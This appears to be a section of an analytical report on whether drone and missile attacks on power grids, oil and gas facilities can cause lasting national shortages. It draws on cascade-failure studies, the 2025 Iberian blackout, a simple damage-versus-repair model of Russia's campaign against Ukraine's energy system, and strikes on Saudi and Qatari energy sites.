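In March 2010 the military strategist Larry Wortzel told a US House committee that Chinese researchers had published a paper on how to attack a small part of the American grid and cause "a cascading failure of the entire U.S.", according to a New York Times report quoted in National Review's *China Tells the World How to Cripple the U.S. Grid*. The paper was *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid* (Wang and Rong, 2009). Wang told the newspaper that he had been looking for ways to make power grids more stable.

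Wang and Rong used a topological model, which estimated the load at each point in the grid from its connections on the map and passed that load to the point's neighbours when it failed. They reported that, under some conditions, failures at lightly loaded points could do more damage than failures at heavily loaded ones. This finding was the basis for the fear that a small, unimportant part of the grid could bring down the rest.

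Hines and colleagues tested that idea with their power-flow model. Removing ten points that carried little power blacked out only 5 per cent of the load on average, a quarter of the figure for random failures. They note that Wang and Rong defined load differently, so the two studies did not test exactly the same thing. But the power flowing through a point is the relevant measure for a real grid, and Hines and colleagues did not find the alarming result when they used it.

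Another problem with the claim about the entire United States is that Wang and Rong's data covered only the western grid, as reflected in the 2009 IT World Canada headline *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid*. The country has three separate grids, in the west, the east and Texas, with only limited connections between them. A model of one cannot show that a cascade would cross into the others, so the paper gives almost no support to the claim made about it in Congress.

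Hines and colleagues discredited one supposedly easy way to bring down the American grid, but they also found that deliberate damage to a few points could cause large blackouts. ScienceDaily (2010) therefore overstated the grid's resilience when it reported the work as showing why it would be hard for terrorists to bring the grid down.

### The nine substations

In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States could suffer a coast-to-coast blackout if saboteurs disabled nine of its 55,000 transmission substations on a very hot day. Smith (2014), *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*, drew on interviews with people who knew about an unpublished analysis by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between American states.

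Unlike Wang and Rong, FERC's staff used a power-flow model. In 2013, according to Smith, they simulated the loss of various combinations of important substations in all three American systems, and different sets of nine produced similar results. Experts told her the number needed would vary with demand and with which power stations were available, so nine was a minimum for a grid under strain.

FERC declined to discuss the analysis or release it, and the newspaper did not print the list of substations. *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (Friedman, 2015) confirms that FERC staff analyzed the grid and identified critical substations. Friedman, then the Department of Energy's inspector general, had already said that the leaked material should have been classified (*Tighter control of grid security information urged*, Physics Today, 2014). A senior FERC official said the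 material would "serve as a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks" (*FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*, E&E News). Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC when the staff did the work, replied that it drew on public sources and that he considered it unclassified.

The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim. They do not know how the staff modelled load shedding, how quickly one substation failed after another, or what operators could do between failures. In the four-line example, these details determine whether the city loses a sixth of its supply or all of it.

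Some federal officials told Smith that the conclusions might overstate the grid's vulnerability. Other experts defended the conclusions, saying that simulations widely used in the industry had given similar results. Wellinghoff thought that fewer than 100 substations needed protection from physical attack, and that protecting them would not be an enormous task or extremely expensive. FERC ordered the industry to draw up standards for physical security the same month the article appeared.

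The claim that the grid would be down for at least 18 months came from a different document, a FERC memo written to brief senior officials. The memo assumed more damage than the loss of nine substations. FERC's director of external affairs wrote it, and said his job had been to help simplify the analysis. A power-flow model calculates how electricity moves and cannot show how long repairs would take. The 18-month estimate therefore rests on a judgement about replacing equipment, and press accounts that combine it with the nine substations overstate what the simulation showed.

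The simulation could well be accurate about the first hours after such an attack, since Hines and colleagues also found that a small number of deliberate failures can cause a large blackout. There is much less reason to believe the whole country would be without power for a year and a half.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascade blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal without any attack, and about 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its briefing on the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the blackout the most severe on the European grid in more than 20 years.

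It was a sunny spring day, and wind and solar power supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation, mostly in the south-west. Ten conventional power stations were helping to control the voltage, fewer than usual. Shortly after noon, the frequency, voltage and power flows began to oscillate, in two episodes of a few minutes each. The operators reconnected ten transmission lines and reduced exports to France. This calmed the oscillations, but it also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power.

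Spain's grid operator had called up another conventional power station to help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour to become available, according to MIT's *3 questions shedding light why power grids go dark*. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time.

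During the next minute, the output of large wind and solar plants fell by about 500 megawatts. Most of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped because its voltage was too high. This disconnected plants supplying 355 megawatts, which had also been absorbing a large amount of reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Nineteen seconds later, plants supplying 727 megawatts tripped, followed within about a second by plants supplying another 928 megawatts.

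Those trips came to about 2,000 megawatts, less than 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts that Spain was using, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. But every plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest. Albustami and Taha (2025) point out in *The Iberian Blackout* that the failure spread through the loss of equipment that was holding the voltage down, whereas the usual cascade spreads through overloaded lines. Relays at some plants worsened the failure by tripping at voltages the plants should have been able to withstand.

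As power stations disconnected, the frequency fell and automatic load shedding began. Load shedding saves the city in the four-line example, but in Spain and Portugal it raised the voltage further, because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and putting load on the lines. Bialek notes that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. At 12:33:21, relays cut the overhead lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading across Europe. The blackout was complete by 12:33:24, less than a minute and a half after the first plants tripped.

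The panel found no single cause, although many commentators blamed renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Portugal, which did use renewable plants to control voltage, had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought it down too. The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning. These checks cover the steady state after the loss of one component, and they do not usually include the voltage at which each plant's relay will trip.

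ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind. Such blackouts may not remain unusual, since ENTSO-E also attributed one in North Macedonia to excessive voltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News. The event matters for assessing the danger from drones because it shows that an unexpected chain of small failures can black out two countries faster than a person can respond.

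The recovery was quick. Operators had a line from France working again by 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, according to a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025). In Spain, they also began to rebuild the grid from within, using hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Portugal had more trouble because its two plants of this kind failed at first and started only at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m. The last customers got their power back after around 17 hours, according to UKERC.

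### Disconnection and destruction

Recovery took less than a day because the relays had protected the equipment. Operators had to restart power stations and reconnect lines in a careful order, but they had little equipment to replace. Unlike a cascade, which mostly disconnects working equipment, an attack destroys some of it.

An attack can also damage equipment without causing a cascade. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 large transformers at a Californian substation, but operators avoided a local blackout by rerouting power around the site, according to WGBH's *Small-Scale Attacks Could Bring Down U.S. Power Grid, Report Says* (2014). The Iberian blackout, by contrast, cut power to 55 million people but left very little equipment to repair.

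In the four-line example, suppose drones destroy two of the lines and the other two trip from overload, so the whole city loses power. A few hours later, operators reconnect the two undamaged lines, which can carry 200 of the 240 units the city needs. This ends the blackout but leaves the city 40 units short, a sixth of its usual supply, until crews rebuild at least one of the destroyed lines. The cascade makes the first day far worse but does not change the size of the shortage in the months that follow.

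A real recovery could be slower than this. Damage may block the routes that operators need for restarting power stations, and the trouble in Portugal shows that a restart can go wrong even without damage. A further attack during the restart could cause another collapse. Some destroyed equipment would also take a long time to replace, since manufacturers can need more than a year to make a large transformer (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

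The premise that failures spread is therefore fairly plausible if it means that an attack on part of a grid could briefly black out a whole country. Accidents already do this, and UKERC quotes the engineer Keith Bell's estimate that one or two major power failures affect large regions or entire countries somewhere in the world every year. Countries do not regularly collapse as a result, so a short national blackout is not enough to cause collapse. The premise is much weaker if lasting damage has to spread, because equipment that has only tripped can come back within hours.

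## Damage against repair: the campaign on Ukraine's power system

A blackout turns into a shortage lasting months only if the attacker breaks equipment faster than crews can repair it. Russia has been trying to do this to Ukraine's power system since the autumn of 2022.

### A simple model

Suppose attacks disable a gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity each week, and crews repair a share r of the outstanding damage. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the outstanding damage is D at the start of a week, then a week later it is

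D − rD + a

The damage stops growing once crews repair as much in a week as the attacks disable, which happens when rD = a. It therefore settles at

D = a / r

With attacks that disable 1 GW a week and r = 0.2, the damage builds up over about three months and settles at 5 GW. If crews work half as fast (r = 0.1), it settles at 10 GW. Doubling the repair rate therefore lowers the eventual damage as much as stopping half of the attacks.

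Repairs gradually undo the damage from a single attack. If an attacker disables 5 GW in one night and does not strike again, 4 GW are still out of service after a week, 1.6 GW after five weeks and about 0.5 GW after ten. To keep 5 GW out of service, the attacker must disable another gigawatt every week. The supply and penetration premises must therefore hold for as long as the shortage is meant to last.

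The model's weak point is the fixed share, which implies that twice as much damage gets twice as much repair work. That is true only while there are crews and parts to spare. If every crew is already busy, they can repair only a fixed amount, say 0.8 GW a week. Attacks of 0.7 GW a week would then leave almost no backlog, while attacks of 1 GW a week would add 0.2 GW to it every week until there was nothing left to hit. Real repair work probably falls between a fixed share and a fixed amount.

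### Parts that take months to replace

In the model, the average repair takes 1/r weeks, so the backlog settles at the weekly damage multiplied by the average repair time. Repair times vary greatly. Suppose attacks disable 1 GW a week, and nine-tenths of the damage takes two weeks to repair on average, while the remaining tenth needs a part that takes 50 weeks to arrive. The quick repairs would eventually account for 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 GW, of the backlog, and the slow ones for 0.1 × 50, or 5 GW. The slow part would take years to reach that level and would be about 2 GW after six months.

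Large transformers, which change the voltage between parts of the grid, are the best-known example of equipment that is slow to replace. Manufacturers often build them to order, so a spare from another site may not fit, and a new one can take more than a year. Utilities can shorten the wait by sharing spares, but only if one of them has a transformer with the right voltage and size.

Ukraine has improvised a system of this kind. Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* reports that energy companies have used equipment from other power stations and searched Europe for transformers and turbines. Donated equipment goes to shared warehouses. In a report on the winter of 2025–26, the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) counted 114 shipments into the warehouses, weighing about 1,700 tonnes, and 405 shipments out to energy companies, weighing about 3,300 tonnes. Since nearly twice as much went out as came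 in, the warehouses must have drawn on older stock. Weight is a crude measure of help, because a single large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes.

According to the magazine Outlook India, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy security, found in its 2026 assessment that a lack of replacement equipment was limiting repairs in Ukraine, and recommended strategic reserves of transformers and switchgear. A reserve cuts the wait for replacements from a year to days or weeks, but only until it runs out.

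Drone damage is usually among the quickest to repair. *Racing against the next winter*, an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reports that drones that reach their targets generally can't destroy larger facilities because they carry too little explosive, and that crews can usually repair the damage within a few hours to half a day. If drones knocked out 1 GW every day and each repair took half a day, only about 0.5 GW would be out of service on average.

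OSW's rule has exceptions. In September 2025, drones severely damaged a thermal power station that crews had recently rebuilt, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). Russia's newer drones are also faster, so the rule may become less reliable.

### Four years of strikes

DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, counted at least 64 massive attacks on the country's energy infrastructure between the start of the full-scale invasion and early 2026. Russia used about 12,700 attack drones and 2,900 missiles in these attacks. The count includes only attacks that the energy ministry or Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, described as massive. Smaller strikes happen almost every day, and the ministry has counted nearly 6,000 attacks of all sizes on the energy system, according to OSW.

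DiXi Group divides the massive attacks into four campaigns. The first, in which Russia relied mainly on missiles, began in September 2022, spread to the whole country that autumn and lasted until March 2023. On 15 November an attack cut off about 10 million consumers, and on 23 November the whole power system failed, leaving most consumers without electricity. Operators got the grid running again, and Russia has not caused another blackout on that scale, although it has since used far more weapons.

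The second campaign ran from March to August 2024 and the third from November 2024 to March 2025. Drones became the main weapon in the fourth, which began in July 2025. Russia used more than 600 of them on a single day in October and again in December. It used about 2,800 missiles and drones in its massive attacks on energy from 2022 to 2024, and about 12,800 in 2025 and early 2026.

The IEA's figures for dispatchable capacity, meaning power stations that can produce on demand, rise and fall with the attacks.

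| Time | Capacity available | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 38 GW | |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW | Occupation, destruction and damage |
| After spring 2024 | 12 GW | Concentrated attacks |
| Before winter 2024–25 | 15 GW | Repairs |
| October 2025 | 17.6 GW | Repairs and new capacity |

The last figure is the energy ministry's forecast of total capacity, so it may not cover exactly the same power stations as the others. Still, supply clearly recovered when the attacks eased. From June to September 2025 Ukraine exported more electricity than it imported, and its September exports of 635 gigawatt-hours were the highest for any month since the invasion.

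Some of the early losses came from occupation rather than from missiles and drones. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Kalynych and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian troops occupied several power stations, including a nuclear one whose loss removed 6 GW. Repair crews cannot restore a power station behind enemy lines, but none of the scenarios of collapse by drone swarm includes an army that could occupy one.

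### The winter of 2025–26

Over the winter Russia launched nearly 19,000 attack drones, 738 missiles and more than 14,670 guided bombs at Ukraine, according to President Zelensky's totals in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine endures harshest winter of war* (2026). These totals cover every kind of target, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the share aimed at the power system. Kyiv Post counts more than 5,000 Shahed-type drones in attacks on energy from December to March. OSW counts more than 7,000 drones at Ukrenergo's facilities alone in less than two months. The two evidently count differently, but both put the number in the thousands.

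From October 2025 to early March 2026, Russia damaged more than 9 GW of generating capacity, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, and crews partly restored 3.5 GW of it. On 15 January the country needed about 18 GW, but the system could supply only about 11 GW. The government declared a state of emergency in the power sector the next day. Zelensky and his ministers supplied most of these numbers, and outsiders struggle to check them. Carr and colleagues rely largely on Ukrainian news and social media because the government restricts official data, and they describe their information as "ever-shrinking and uncertain".

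Even so, the totals allow a rough estimate of Ukraine's repair rate. The period lasted about 22 weeks, so Russia damaged about 0.41 GW a week on average. At the end, about 5.5 GW was still out of service. The model gives that result if crews repaired about 5 per cent of the outstanding damage each week. If the attacks had continued at the same pace, the outstanding damage would eventually have levelled off at about 8 GW. If they had stopped, crews would have needed about three months to halve the backlog.

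The estimate treats partly restored power stations as fully restored, so the true rate may have been lower. But the ministry may have counted some power stations twice because Russia hit them again after crews repaired them. The pace of repair also varied. Carr and colleagues estimate that capacity rose by about 1.4 GW between December and January, even after subtracting new losses, which is much faster than the winter average.

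Heating was harder to restore than electricity. Many Ukrainian cities pipe hot water to apartment blocks from a few central plants, and a city that loses one cannot import hot water from abroad as it can electricity. On several occasions about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment blocks went without heat for days, affecting an estimated 2 million people, according to OSW. The destruction of one plant in early February permanently cut off about 1,100 blocks. Kyiv Post reports that the heating in one district of nearly 300,000 people was off for a month while temperatures fell to −15°C.

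The outages caused further damage. Staff had to drain old heating systems to stop them from freezing, and pipes often burst when hot water returned. Repeatedly switching electricity off and on also wears out equipment. On 31 January, after the attacks and severe cold had weakened the system, outages cascaded across seven Ukrainian regions and Moldova. The simple model leaves out these effects. If each gigawatt that Russia disabled led to a further 0.2 GW of breakdowns, the backlog would be a fifth larger for the same number of attacks.

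By the second week of March, the electricity shortage had fallen from 5–6 GW to about 1 GW, according to Kyiv Post. Repairs alone cannot explain the drop, because crews had partly restored only 3.5 GW over the whole winter. The weather, which had made the damage worse in January, also helped reduce the shortage. Kyiv had warmed to 12°C, so people used less heating, and longer days increased solar output.

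Ukraine resumed electricity exports to Moldova on 5 March and to Hungary and Romania on 21 March. This was a sign of recovery, but it did not mean that all the damage had been repaired. A country can have surplus power at noon and too little in the evening, and Ukraine still imported about 25,000 megawatt-hours a day throughout March.

### How much capacity Ukraine lost

Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine lost "up to 50%" of all its electricity generation to Russian attacks. It also reports that more than 80 per cent of the country's thermal capacity (power stations that burn coal or gas) was destroyed, damaged or temporarily unavailable because of fighting and occupation. Some reports say that Russia has destroyed 80 per cent of Ukraine's generation rather than half, but the 80 per cent figure leaves out the nuclear power stations, which supply about half of the country's electricity, and includes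 thermal stations that Russia captured.

DiXi Group estimates that Russia has occupied, damaged or destroyed about two-thirds of Ukraine's pre-war capacity. OSW puts the damage during the winter of 2025–26 at more than half of the capacity available just before that winter. The IEA's numbers are consistent with OSW's estimate, since 9 GW is 51 per cent of 17.6 GW.

These percentages measure how much Russia has hit or captured, not how much is out of service. Of the eight large thermal power stations belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's biggest private energy company, Russia occupies three and has struck the other five. This method counts all eight as lost, but at least three were still generating in November 2026. Comparing available supply with demand is a better way to judge whether damage persists. In January 2026 Ukraine could supply about 61 per cent of the electricity it needed.

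### The attacks of autumn 2026

After the winter, the energy minister planned to restore 4 GW and add 1.5 GW of new capacity at small sites before the next winter, according to OSW. Either the repair rate estimated above or the winter average of 0.16 GW a week would have restored about 4 GW by early September. The plan was therefore realistic without further mass attacks, but Russia resumed them at the end of the summer.

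On 3 November, Russia launched its biggest attack of the year on Ukraine's energy system, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year*. Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones struck ten regions and stopped generation at three of DTEK's thermal power stations. The newspaper published the article during the attack, so its account may not include all the damage.

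Officials recorded 128 targeted attacks on the energy, oil and gas sectors in the week to about 8 November, with 219 cases of damage. The following week they recorded 116 attacks and 161 cases of damage, according to Outlook India. More than 40 strikes on energy followed in the first three days of December, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian news. That is about 13 a day, somewhat fewer than in mid-November. These counts show that the pressure was constant, but they are a poor measure of the model's *a*, because breaking a small piece of local equipment counts the same as stopping a power station.

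UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* reports that DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions in November, its highest monthly total of the full-scale war. Nearly 4 million of these were in the Odesa region, which had about 2.4 million inhabitants before the war, so the company must have counted many homes several times. If the region has about a million households, each lost and regained power about four times on average. The head of DTEK's grid business said that crews had repaired some facilities dozens of times.

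The h.ua digest gives a national total of nearly 15 million restored connections for the same month, which probably includes similar repeats. Crews can reconnect only customers who have lost power, so a record number of restorations also means a record number of outages. The total is good evidence that crews could work very quickly, but it doesn't show whether the backlog was growing or shrinking.

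The shortage also had a different cause from the previous winter's. Zelensky said on 7 November that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but that damaged networks could not carry enough of it to Kyiv and several other regions. The model counts only generating capacity, so it cannot represent a region losing power while power stations elsewhere have electricity to spare.

DiXi Group forecasts a maximum power shortage of 2.57 GW in the winter of 2026–27, with too little power in 8 per cent of hours, if the weather is moderate and there are no significant new losses of generation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. If Russia intensifies its attacks, the maximum rises to 5.67 GW and the share of hours to 68 per cent. A long cold spell as well would raise the maximum to 6.67 GW. The mildest forecast leaves out damage to the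 networks supplying large cities, so it may be too optimistic for a place like Kyiv.

The IEA's 2026 assessment is that a shortage is also likely, according to РБК-Украина's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне*. The IEA concludes that imports cannot fully cover the shortage, and that connecting generators already delivered to Ukraine would be one of the most effective remedies this winter. Outlook India reports that the IEA considers Ukraine better prepared than a year earlier, but that Russia's new jet-powered drones are harder to intercept.

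By early December, repairs showed signs of slowing. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the grid operator extended scheduled outages to most regions for 4 December and that the energy minister accused Russia of striking repair crews. UA.News' *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv* reports that crews in the city had to stop work at every air-raid alert while colder weather was raising demand. Heavier attacks and slower repairs multiply each other's effect on the backlog. If attacks increase by a quarter and the repair rate falls by a fifth, the backlog settles 56 per cent higher, because 1.25 ÷ 0.8 is about 1.56.

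### Why the grid kept working

Rationing did the most to balance supply and demand on the worst days. When Ukraine needed 18 GW in January and had 11, operators had to cut 7 GW of demand, more than repairs or imports could have replaced in time. Some districts in and around Kyiv had electricity for only two to six hours a day. But the cuts kept the remaining equipment from overloading, as load shedding does for the city with four lines. Operators were still doing this in December 2026, when they cut power in the Dnipro region to protect undamaged parts of the grid, according to UA.News' *In Dnipro, Russian attacks damaged six DTEK facilities* (2026).

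Most of the remaining supply came from nuclear power. Ukraine still controls three nuclear power stations with 7.7 GW of combined capacity. Russia has not struck them directly, but it has damaged the networks around them, and DiXi Group counts at least seven attacks that forced reactors to reduce their output or shut down. After the attack of 7 February 2026, nuclear output temporarily fell by about half, according to bne IntelliNews. Ukraine's survival therefore depended partly on Russia's restraint, which another attacker might not show.

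Imports covered about 20 per cent of Ukraine's electricity consumption over the winter, according to OSW. They rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November 2025 to 1.26 million in February, when they averaged about 1.9 GW. Ukraine could import this much because it had connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022 and later expanded the connections. By January 2026, Ukraine and Moldova together could import up to 2.45 GW.

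They did not always use that capacity. On 13 January, when households faced about ten hours of planned outages, imports reached the limit in only four hours, and more than 1 GW of capacity went unused during eight hours. Carr and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including bottlenecks inside Ukraine and caps on the price importers could charge. Some of the shortage may therefore have come from market rules rather than missile damage.

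Imports also depend on politics. Hungary supplied nearly half of Ukraine's imports in February, while the Hungarian and Slovak governments were threatening to stop exporting electricity in a dispute over Russian oil. Neither did so, except that Slovakia withdrew from an agreement on emergency supplies, a step Ukrenergo expected to have little effect.

Repair crews brought back capacity that many people had given up on. DTEK alone had up to 4,000 employees working on repairs. It told Kyiv Post that 97 per cent of the damage it had suffered was either repaired or under repair, a figure that combines finished jobs with ones that might take months. After three winters of attacks, the crews knew which parts they needed and could start work as soon as the military let them in.

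Money and equipment from abroad helped Ukraine keep up the pace of repairs. Partner countries and organisations had contributed about €691 million to its energy support fund by March 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. A country that had to pay for everything itself while its economy shrank might repair less each winter.

About 900 megawatts of small generators came into service over the winter, less than a tenth of the supply available on 15 January. Their main advantage is that no single strike can disable many of them. But the IEA found that connecting delivered equipment often took months, and that few local generators and batteries could keep running when the main grid failed.

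Air defence reduced the damage, and the IEA called it the best protection for energy infrastructure. Energy workers said concrete barriers and nets also helped, although investigators suspect that officials took bribes on contracts to build some of them. OSW worried most about ballistic missiles. The American PAC-3 is the only type of interceptor available to Ukraine that can stop them. Ukraine had received about 650 of these since 2022, while fighting in the Middle East had used up more than a year's production in two weeks.

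### Ukraine as a test of the claim

The scale of the campaign makes it strong evidence against easy predictions of collapse. In one winter Russia launched nearly twice as many drones as the 10,000 that Bucci called unstoppable, along with hundreds of missiles. Human planners chose the targets and adapted their plans from one year to the next. Yet Ukraine kept rationing and importing electricity and repairing equipment, and within weeks of the worst shortages it was exporting some electricity again. Parts of Kyiv had no heating for a month, which was a disaster for residents, but most of the country did not go without essential services for months.

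The result is even less encouraging for an attacker with only cheap drones. If OSW is right that crews can usually repair drone damage within hours, missiles probably did much of the lasting harm. Without missiles, the winter would very probably have gone better for Ukraine, but nobody outside the two governments can calculate how much better, because public sources do not separate the damage by weapon.

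Larger countries would also be harder to wear down. The United States has more than 1,200 GW of generating capacity, roughly 70 times what Ukraine had in October 2025. If the effort needed rose in proportion, an attacker would have to launch more than a million drones and about 50,000 missiles in a winter. This comparison is crude, because American power stations have far less protection than Ukrainian ones. Cascading failures could also multiply the early damage, though not the lasting shortage.

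In other ways Ukraine was unusually well placed to survive. Carr and colleagues point out that it began the war with more power stations than it needed, particularly coal-fired ones. A country with little spare capacity would face shortages after far smaller losses. Ukraine also had neighbours willing to sell it electricity and allies willing to send equipment. An isolated island could not have imported a fifth of its electricity, as Ukraine did, and would have had no quick way to make up the difference.

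The attacks also grew gradually, so Ukraine had time to learn from each winter. A country attacked for the first time might lack many of Ukraine's shared stocks and practised routines. If Russia had instead disabled 9 GW on a single night in October 2025, Ukraine would have had less than 9 GW left, below even the January low. If crews repaired 5 per cent of the backlog each week, about 2.4 GW would still have been out of service six months later. If they could repair only 0.16 GW a week however much was broken, the figure would have been about 4.9 GW. Both repair rates fit the winter's totals, so Ukraine's record does not show how quickly a country would recover from one very large attack.

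The persistence premise is therefore plausible in a limited form. Continued attacks by a state with Russia's weapons can keep a country short of electricity for months and leave some cities without heating for weeks. Nobody has shown that drones alone can do this to a whole country, and even Russia's mixed campaign has produced rationing rather than collapse. But OSW warned in the spring that another winter as severe as the last, combined with a shortage of interceptors, could bring Ukraine "to the brink of a severe systemic crisis". It was too early to judge that warning in December 2026, when the next winter had only just begun.

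## Fuel, transport and food supply

Petrol, wheat and tinned food can be stored, so an oil company or a supermarket usually has days or weeks to respond to a disruption, whereas grid operators have seconds when a power station fails. An attacker who wants to cause a national shortage of these goods therefore has to do damage that lasts longer than the stocks.

### How stocks delay a shortage

Suppose a country uses 100 units of fuel a day, produces all of it at home and has 3,000 units in its tanks. If an attack stops a fifth of production, the country has to take 20 units a day from the tanks, which last 150 days. A stock of size S lasts

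T = S / (u − d)

days, where u is daily use and d is the amount that still arrives each day. If people also use a tenth less fuel, the country takes only 10 units a day from the tanks and they last 300 days. If crews repair the damage before then, nobody has to go without.

Damage also spreads differently, because losing one refinery does not overload the others. A fuel shortage can still spread to hauliers, farms and shops, but only as fast as tanks and shelves empty, which gives people time to find another supplier or use less.

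Stocks help only if they hold the right product in the right place. Crude oil doesn't help drivers if the refineries have stopped, and goods in a warehouse can't reach a town if the lorries have no diesel. Once used, stocks also have to be refilled before they can help again.

### Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit two oil sites in Saudi Arabia, the Khurais field and the Abqaiq processing plant, which is the largest of its kind in the world. According to the Saudi account in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Defense Ministry displays Iranian drones, cruise missiles*, the attackers launched four missiles at Khurais and 18 drones and three missiles at Abqaiq, but the three missiles fell short. If that account is right, drones did all the damage at Abqaiq.

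The attack stopped production of 5.7 million barrels of oil a day, more than half of Saudi Arabia's output and about 5 per cent of the world's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*. It stopped far more output per drone than any other attack in this report.

Production recovered quickly. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made initial repairs and restored output to 10 million barrels a day within ten days, according to S&P Global. A month after the attack it was pumping 9.9 million, the same as before (DiPaola, 2019, *Saudi Aramco Says Damage From Drone Attacks That Plunged World Oil Market*). Its full capacity of 12 million was not due back until the end of November.

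Aramco could resume normal output before it had finished the repairs because Abqaiq could process 7 million barrels a day and had been processing about 4.9 million. The company also delivered oil from storage, offered some customers a different grade of crude, and sent less to its own refineries while it bought fuel abroad. One analyst told DiPaola that it was unclear whether the repaired plant was removing all the impurities, so the recovery may have been less complete than it appeared from the figures.

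The attack affected consumers mainly through prices. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from $60.22 a barrel to $69.02 on the first trading day after the attack. Four weeks later it had fallen back to $60.51. But Aramco had less spare capacity than usual until the end of November, so a second attack before then would have been harder to absorb.

### The Gulf in 2026

The Gulf states faced many more attacks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By 30 July, Iran and allied groups in Iraq had carried out at least 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in six Gulf countries, according to *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), by the conflict data organisation ACLED. ACLED classes 48 per cent of these as attacks on energy, a category that includes power stations and desalination plants.

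About 71 per cent of the attacks caused damage. This figure and Withington's one-in-ten rule of thumb could both be right, because ACLED counts attacks rather than drones. If each attack consisted of 12 drones with a one-in-ten chance of hitting, at least one would hit in 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, of attacks.

Much of the drone damage was short-lived. Aramco halted its 550,000-barrel-a-day refinery at Ras Tanura after a drone attack in the first days of the war and later restarted it, according to gCaptain's *Here's A List Of Gulf Energy Infrastructure Damaged In Iran War* (2026). In April, a drone attack on a pumping station cut the flow through Saudi Arabia's main east–west pipeline by 700,000 barrels a day. Within days, the pipeline was back to its full 7 million barrels a day and the attacked refineries were working normally, according to the official statement in Al Bawaba's *Saudi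 Arabia restores full oil capacity after drone strikes*.

Later attacks did more damage. In July a Houthi strike closed the 400,000-barrel-a-day Jizan refinery, and repairs were expected to last until mid-August, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Strike Took Saudi Refinery Offline Through Mid-August* (2026). Drones hit Abqaiq again that month. In September drones destroyed another pumping station on the pipeline. Scores of bulldozers were working on a replacement by the next day, and oil was flowing again within days, according to The Korea Times' *How Aramco learned to keep pumping oil under fire* (2026).

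Aramco had set up rapid-response teams after the 2019 attack. Its chief executive, Amin Nasser, says that they respond more than six times faster than the industry average, and that 90 per cent of repair materials are made in Saudi Arabia or already in a local warehouse. He has an interest in reassuring customers, but the repairs to the pipeline support his general point. In the repair model, Aramco has raised its repair rate, r, by buying parts in advance.

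Iranian missiles did the longest-lasting damage when they hit Ras Laffan in Qatar on 18 and 19 March. The state company QatarEnergy liquefies natural gas there for shipping. The missiles damaged two of the site's 14 production lines, and those two had supplied about 17 per cent of Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG). In LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026), the energy minister estimates that repairs will take three to five years and that the lost revenue will be about $20 billion a year.

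The delay comes mainly from waiting for replacement parts. Only three manufacturers make the turbines that QatarEnergy needs, and delivery was expected to take two to four years, according to The National's *Months expected until Qatar’s Ras Laffan LNG site resumes full operations* (2026). Manufacturers already had backlogs of that length when the year began, partly because data centres needed so much power equipment, according to the consultancy Rystad Energy in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *25 billion in Middle East war damage to disrupt energy supply chains*. A rich country cannot shorten such a queue much by paying more. In December the minister said that the two lines would restart by mid-2029 (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*), which is ahead of schedule but still more than three years after the attack.

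Qatar exported so little gas mainly because its ships could not safely leave the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Most of its production lines were intact despite the damage. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy was still producing very little in the autumn, although its chief executive said it could return to normal within weeks of the strait reopening.

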